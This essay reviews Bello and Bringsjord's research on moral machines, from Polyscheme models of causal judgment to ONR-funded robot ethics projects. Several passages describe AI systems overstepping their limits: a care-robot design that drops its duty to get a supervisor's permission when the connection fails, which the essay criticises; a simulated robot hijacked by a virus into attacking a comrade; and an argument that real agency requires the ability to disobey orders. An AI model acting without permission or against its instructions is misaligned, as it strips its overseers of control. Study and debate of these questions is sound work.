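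Bello and Guarini (2010), in *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, made the correction in step 5 more general. The self and the other person are the same in the imagined world, so if a proposition holds there for the self but not for the other person, a rule overrides the self's version. The program can also use this rule to imagine its past or future self. When it considers what it believes now, the identity is Same(self, self), so it has nothing to override and its beliefs keep their full strength. The program therefore already treated other people and other times as departures from the here and now, and the theory Bello and Bringsjord added in 2013 is about such departures.

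### Adding psychological distance

The theory comes from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. Psychological distance is how remote something feels, and *Climate Change From a Distance* lists its four dimensions as when an event happens, where, to whom and whether it happens at all. People think about remote things more abstractly. For example, someone might think of next year's holiday as a rest by the sea, but think about tomorrow's in terms of packing a passport and setting an alarm for five. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* compares abstract thinking to a bird's view of a whole forest and concrete thinking to a small animal's view from the ground among the trees. This contrast is very close to Knobe and Nichols's idea of zooming.

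Bello and Bringsjord hypothesise that mindreading and the organisation of concepts together might explain a significant portion of the variance in people's answers. They use psychological distance to constrain how the program organises concepts. The spasm case shows how this could work. The explanation below is a reconstruction from the 2007 and 2010 programs, and the role it gives to distance is conjecture.

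The program recognises John as an agent and imagines being him. It also represents a chain of causes, in which the disease leads to the spasm, the spasm to the twitch, the twitch to the fall of the glass, and the fall to the noise. Let S(d) be the set of things that count as part of John at distance d. The program then needs only one test:

John caused an event if at least one of its causes belongs to S(d).

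When asked whether John caused the twitch, the program represents him concretely, as separate from his nerves, and S(d) contains only his choices. None of those choices led to the twitch, so the answer is no. When asked whether he caused the noise, the program represents the scene abstractly, with John as one object alongside the table and the glass. S(d) now includes his nerves and arm, and the causal chain to the noise runs through them, so the answer is yes. In the bee study, the same test gives "no" for the trembling hand and "yes" for the other three cases.

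The model's answers agree with the students' in all six rows, if 3.95 counts as a "no". But a yes-or-no test can't explain why the students were undecided about the trembling hand, or why they were less sure about the milk than about the hand when John chose to move. Polyscheme's graded evidence could produce intermediate answers, but a modeller would have to justify the grades.

It is also unclear what makes the noise distant. It happens about a second after the twitch and a metre away, John is no more of a stranger when the glass lands, and both events certainly happened. The relation may run in both directions, since thinking abstractly can also make things feel more remote, as *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* explains. A question about the noise might therefore make people think more abstractly without first making the noise feel more distant. In that case, abstraction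 explains the result and distance adds little to the explanation.

Experimenters could easily test whether distance adds anything by varying it directly. On this reconstruction, people should agree more readily that John caused his arm to twitch if the twitch will happen next year or in a remote country, or if John is a stranger rather than their brother. Cossara's rule predicts no such differences, because the twitch is involuntary in every case.

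### How much does the model explain?

Knobe and Nichols's test on the spasm ratings gave t(38) = 4.6. The choice of statement therefore accounts for t² / (t² + 38), or about 36%, of the variance, which measures how widely the answers spread. The other 64% is variation among people who rated the same statement. A model that captured only the effect of the statement could explain at most 36% of the variance. To explain more, it would have to represent differences between people, such as how close each of them feels to John.

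The abstract of the 2013 paper reports "initial results" and presents them mainly as a gain in method. These results suggest that studying folk concepts can enrich theories of cognitive architecture and make data from such studies easier to interpret systematically. The abstract doesn't mention a numerical fit to people's ratings, a new prediction that experimenters then tested, or a comparison with a rival such as Cossara's rule.

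Bello's work from the same period suggests what kind of test to expect. *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection* (Bello, 2011) modelled experiments in which adults pressed a key as soon as they saw a ball behind a lowered screen. They were slower when neither they nor another watching agent had reason to think the ball was there. Bello said the aim was to reproduce the general pattern, not to fit the data quantitatively, but still reported correlations of 0.939, 0.689 and 0.968 between the program's processing cycles and rough estimates of people's reaction times in the three experiments. The second was not statistically significant (p = .156). The high correlations are encouraging, but each is based on only four conditions, so a single slow condition can produce most of the correlation.

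Bello had reason not to put too much weight on how well a model fits data. Hiatt and Trafton, who prefer models that fit data, cite a 2008 paper he co-wrote for the point that a good fit does not guarantee a plausible model of the mind. This is fair, but Cossara's two-sentence rule gives the right answers about John, so a whole cognitive architecture needs some other advantage. The best argument for Polyscheme is that the imagined worlds and weakened beliefs used in the reconstruction weren't devised for John's case, since they had already explained where Sue would look for her cookie.

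Even a perfect model of these judgments would leave out most of morality. Nobody would blame John for the spasm, and Cossara remarks that he plausibly caused the noise without being morally responsible for it. Knobe and Nichols suggest that people accept the principle that John can't be morally responsible for an outcome unless he caused it. A machine could use this principle to clear people of blame, but it would need some other basis for blaming anyone.

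An earlier experiment by Knobe and Nichols also suggests that blame may not follow the same pattern. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. Only 14% of participants said that a person there could be fully morally responsible. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible. People held him more responsible even though the concrete details should bring him closer, and on the reconstruction a closer view shrinks the self and leaves less for Bill to have caused. Knobe and Nichols think the vivid and emotional story may be the reason, but Bello and Bringsjord's hypothesis does not include emotion.

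## How does the paper fit the Navy's research programme, and what followed?

In October 2013, Bello spoke about military robots at a conference of EUCog, a European network of researchers on artificial cognitive systems. He was then in charge of computational cognitive science and AI at ONR. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he set out a long-term aim of building cognitive architectures with a special emphasis on social cognition. Robots with such an architecture would hold conversations, work out what others believe and intend, and make moral judgments.

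To show how hard mindreading can be, Bello borrowed a story about Juliet, a white philosophy professor. She argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but on the first day of every term she can't help thinking that some students look brighter than others, and the black students are never among them. Bello asked what she believes, what she thinks she believes, and whether a black student in her class would trust her. A robot that recorded only her stated opinions would get the last question wrong.

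Bello also wanted robots to have a model of blame. According to *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, EUCog's conference page for the talk, a robot needs such a model to understand what people think of its choices.

Bello presented this research as a direct response to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's November 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. According to Tucker, in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, the directive bars semi-autonomous weapons from engaging targets that an authorised operator has not already selected, even if the weapons lose contact with the operator. This rule leaves the moral judgment to the operator, so it gives the Navy no obvious reason to build a robot that makes moral judgments. Bello's better argument was that military robots also do disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical work. An unarmed rescue robot may still have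 to choose whom to evacuate first.

*On How to Build a Moral Machine* can't have been a response to the directive, because the philosophy index PhilPapers had already listed it on 1 October 2012. Its abstract doesn't mention funding, and Bello's job isn't evidence that ONR commissioned it. But the paper and the talk have a lot in common.

| The 2013 paper | Bello's talk |
|---|---|
| Theories of moral machines should fit data on human moral cognition | Findings from psychologists, neuroscientists and experimental philosophers should "shape and constrain" design |
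| Models of human cognitive architecture are a good way to study moral judgment | ONR should develop architectures that include moral judgment |
| Mindreading may help to explain people's intuitions about the self and causing things | Robots should recognise beliefs and intentions |
| A machine's explanations should make sense to its human partner | Moral explanation is one of four topics to study |
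| Philosophers disagree about free will, persons and moral agency | (Nothing similar) |
| Rational-actor models are too restrictive | Formalised regulations, rules of engagement and laws of war are too narrow |

The talk and the paper differ most in what they criticise. In the talk, Bello called existing work "point solutions", meaning fixes for single narrow problems, and said that none of it had general moral competence or common sense. This criticism also applies to the 2006 logicist method, which Bello helped devise.

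### The grant for moral robots

In May 2014, Tucker reported that ONR would give $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Yale and Georgetown. The money came from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department scheme that funds teams from several universities. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the project with Bringsjord and the Brown psychologist Bertram Malle. Joshua Knobe, whose experiments were probably the basis for the 2013 case study, and the legal scholar John Mikhail were consultants.

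According to Rensselaer, Bello directed the award as ONR's programme officer. He had earned all his degrees at Rensselaer and had written papers with Bringsjord long before the grant. The project's resemblance to the 2013 paper therefore shouldn't count as independent support for the paper's ideas.

Malle's part followed the plea closely, because the psychology came before the programming. In an interview with Stacey for Brown University, Malle listed four things a morally competent person has: knowledge of the community's norms, the ability to act on them, the ability to notice and evaluate violations, and a vocabulary for justifying or apologising. Malle's laboratory had already searched thesauruses and everyday conversation for moral words. Once the engineers had a prototype, the laboratory would test whether people trusted its judgments and were willing to leave their loved ones in its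 care.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey was critical, telling Tucker that such a robot would not really care and would just follow "a human designer's idea of ethics". Malle's research partly answers the complaint about the designer, since the norms would come from a community, but it does not make the robot care.

In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle described their first changes to DIARC, the software architecture of Scheutz's robots. Their example is a care robot whose patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot needs a remote supervisor's permission to give it, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must also keep the patient's pain as low as possible, so its obligations conflict over whether to give the medication.

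In the modified program, each task comes with a list of impermissible actions, and the robot checks every action against the list. If it finds a match, it looks for a permissible alternative. If there is none, it consults a separate moral reasoner about whether to go ahead anyway, and the task fails unless the reasoner approves. Scheutz and Malle also let people list impermissible outcomes, which is more convenient but much harder to program. The robot must then work out whether an action's result implies something on the list, and that reasoning might never finish.

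They also suggest a way out of the dilemma. If "ought" implies "can", the robot has no duty to get permission from someone it can't reach. They argue that it can drop that duty, and then also the rule against giving medication without permission. The second step doesn't follow, because the robot can easily obey that rule by doing nothing. The design would also be dangerous, since a broken wireless link would release the robot from human oversight.

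### People hold robots to different norms

The project's prize-winning experiments tested how people judge robots. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked people about either a human or a robot that could save four people's lives by taking an action that would kill one other person. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed the robot more when it didn't.

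In *Which robot am I thinking about?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported three more studies that supported the finding about blame. People blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the human more for acting. The difference in expectations looks less well supported. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people's views on what the human and the robot should do were "pretty similar".

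This is a problem for anyone who follows the 2013 plea by fitting a machine to data on how people judge each other. A robot would learn from those data that people blame an agent more for acting than for standing by. It would therefore stand by, and people would blame it more than if it had acted. The designer also needs data on how people judge robots, and those judgments may depend on the robot. In the 2016 studies, people seemed to be imagining a mechanical-looking one.

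### Did Bringsjord follow the plea?

Bringsjord's part of the project was a hierarchy of logics. According to the Tufts HRI Lab, which Scheutz directs, the lowest and fastest level only flags ethically charged situations. The next level combines deduction with analogy, and the higher levels use slower, more expressive logics.

Rensselaer illustrates the need for them with a robot medic ordered to take urgent medication to a field hospital. On the way it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone and must decide whether to stop. If it stops, it finds that the Marine could bleed to death internally without traction, which will cause intense pain, so it must also decide whether it may inflict that pain. Bringsjord argued that the robot has to be able to work this out on board, because no finite set of rules written in advance can cover everything that happens in war.

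Under the 2006 method, a robot whose provers found no answer would have waited for people to step in. A robot medic that waits beside a bleeding Marine has in effect decided not to help, so the new design is an improvement, though it is still logicist.

Psychology influenced what Bringsjord put into the logic. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) sets aside whether free will is real and starts from research on when people call a choice free. People look at whether the action was intentional, whether it fitted the person's desires and whether anything constrained it. To act intentionally, a robot must know what it is doing, which requires beliefs about itself as "I". The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, thinking that some shopper was making a mess. He could do something about the torn bag in his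 own trolley only when he realised "I am making a mess".

Bello and colleagues wrote this kind of belief into a logic called the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus and tested it on a simulated robot infected with a virus. Whenever the robot finds a wounded comrade and intends to help, the virus makes it attack him instead, which in the simulation means pushing him into a lava pit.

In the first version, the robot has a rule that people intend the effects they know their actions will have. It attacks the comrade, observes itself doing so, and concludes that it intended both to help him and to harm him. In the second version, it also has a rule for recognising which actions its own intentions caused. When the virus makes it attack, the robot finds that none of its own intentions caused the attack and shuts itself down. Without the virus, it recognises the help as its own action and heals the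 comrade.

This does about half of what the paper asked for. The concepts come from experiments on ordinary people, but Bello and colleagues didn't compare the robot's conclusions with anyone's judgments, and they largely assumed that people in the same culture share these concepts. They also used a theorem prover instead of the architecture with limited attention. As a defence against hackers, the design works only if the virus doesn't affect the monitoring rule or the off switch, and even then the wounded comrade goes untreated.

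### Bello's later work on attention and blame

By 2015, Bello had moved to the Naval Research Laboratory. He and the computer scientist Will Bridewell developed ARCADIA, a cognitive architecture built around attention. In *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture* (2015), they said they knew of no other architecture with a sophisticated general theory of human attention.

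*There Is No Agency Without Attention* (Bello and Bridewell, 2017) connected this to responsibility through the case of Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while asleep. A Canadian court acquitted him. Parks drove a car and found a knife, which made him an intelligent agent by the usual definitions in AI, so those definitions can't explain why he was not to blame.

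Bello and Bridewell explain it by distinguishing three levels of control. A thermostat responds to its surroundings in fixed ways. A thirsty deer that smells a bear can weigh drinking against running. A person can also think about what she ought to do and stick to her decision despite distractions. For example, a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet might take a sandwich from a shop, walk away, or offer to pay later. To offer to pay later, he has to attend to the rule against stealing and notice that taking the sandwich with permission would not break it. Because Parks was asleep, he could not attend to any rule and so could not stop himself.

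ONR funded this research, though its conclusion is awkward for a navy. Bello and Bridewell think human-level agency requires the ability to do something other than what one is told, and even to break a norm deliberately. The 2006 method was meant to guarantee that a robot would never do anything impermissible. Such a robot would be safer, but on Bello and Bridewell's account it would not be a moral agent of the human kind.

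The blame model Bello had wanted in 2013 came a decade later. *Combining Perception with Structured Knowledge for Rich Causal Reasoning* (Bello, 2023) reports on an ONR-sponsored project that implemented Malle and Andrew Monroe's theory of blame in ARCADIA. The program reads a story one sentence at a time and directs its attention through the theory's steps.

1. It looks for a bad outcome or a broken norm, then for someone who caused it.
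2. It asks whether that person acted intentionally.
3. If so, it looks for the person's reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame.
4. If not, it asks whether the person had a duty to prevent the outcome and was able to. If either answer is no, it assigns little or no blame.

For example, if the program reads that a man wanted to stop George from damaging Molly's car, it treats this as a good reason and revises its judgment. Bello compared the program's judgments as they changed with those of people who had read the same stories. He called the results excellent, but gave only graphs and no measure of fit. This test is still much closer to what the 2013 paper asked for than the virus simulation was, because the program's judgments could have failed to match people's.

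It is also a limited test, because the stories supplied all the information the program needed. In a separate demonstration, ARCADIA processed a traffic video and identified broken norms, including a police officer's failure to answer a call for backup. Bello had planned to combine the two, so that the program could assign blame for actions it detected on video, but he ran short of time and lost staff.

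As part of the same project, Bello and colleagues at Duke University reviewed experiments on causal judgment. They concluded that people mostly treat causing as all or nothing, and that their confidence predicts when they give intermediate answers. If so, the students in the 2013 case study who rated John near the midpoint for his trembling hand may have been unsure. A yes-or-no model like the one reconstructed above would then need a measure of confidence rather than degrees of causing.

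### Bringsjord's return to definitions

Bringsjord went back to choosing an ethical code and proving what follows from it. In the 2023 position paper with Nallur and Louise Dennis, Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu give a four-step plan to control powerful machines. People pick an ethical theory and a code that falls under it, an automated prover reasons from the code, and engineers build that reasoning into the operating system so that all other software must comply, then install the result in a robot. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say they have no serious misgivings about the plan, but admit that the main ethical theories contradict each other and that they have no finished method for combining them.

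Dennis points out that a correct proof can still rest on a bad description of the situation. Suppose a smart home follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intended harm even when the overall result is good. At night it must turn on the lights so that people can escape, but this uses electricity. Somebody has to specify that using the electricity is harmless or is not an intended effect. A person would know this without being told, and this is the sort of common sense that Bello had found missing in 2013.

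Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also present a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist. They define an agent as anything that maps what it perceives to actions, and count it as a moral agent if it can carry out the four steps. They define free will in terms of what a system could do, even if its programming determines that it won't. Nallur and Dennis agree that the theorem follows, but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. In 2013, Bello and Bringsjord wanted to study what ordinary people mean because there were no agreed definitions. Stipulating definitions avoids that work, but anyone who rejects them can also reject the theorem.

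Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also argue that machine learning alone can never automate ethics, because ethical principles are statements and machine learning cannot express them. This seems inconsistent with language models, which learn from text and can state and discuss such principles in ordinary sentences.

### Citations and current Navy funding

Research on trust between people and AI teammates still cited the 2013 paper in 2025, but Bello and Bringsjord seem to have made little use of it. Their 2015 paper on free choice does not cite it, nor do Bello and Bridewell's 2017 paper, Bello's 2023 report, or Bello and Malle's survey of the field, *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023). Bello and Malle found that most programs still dealt with moral decisions, often using rules in formal logic. There was less work on moral judgment, partly because it depends on difficult abilities such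 as mindreading.

The Office of Naval Research still funds research of this general kind. Its *Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming* programme covers cognitive architectures, social cognition and machines that learn a theory of mind by observing their teammates. The programme's published list of topics does not include moral judgment or blame.
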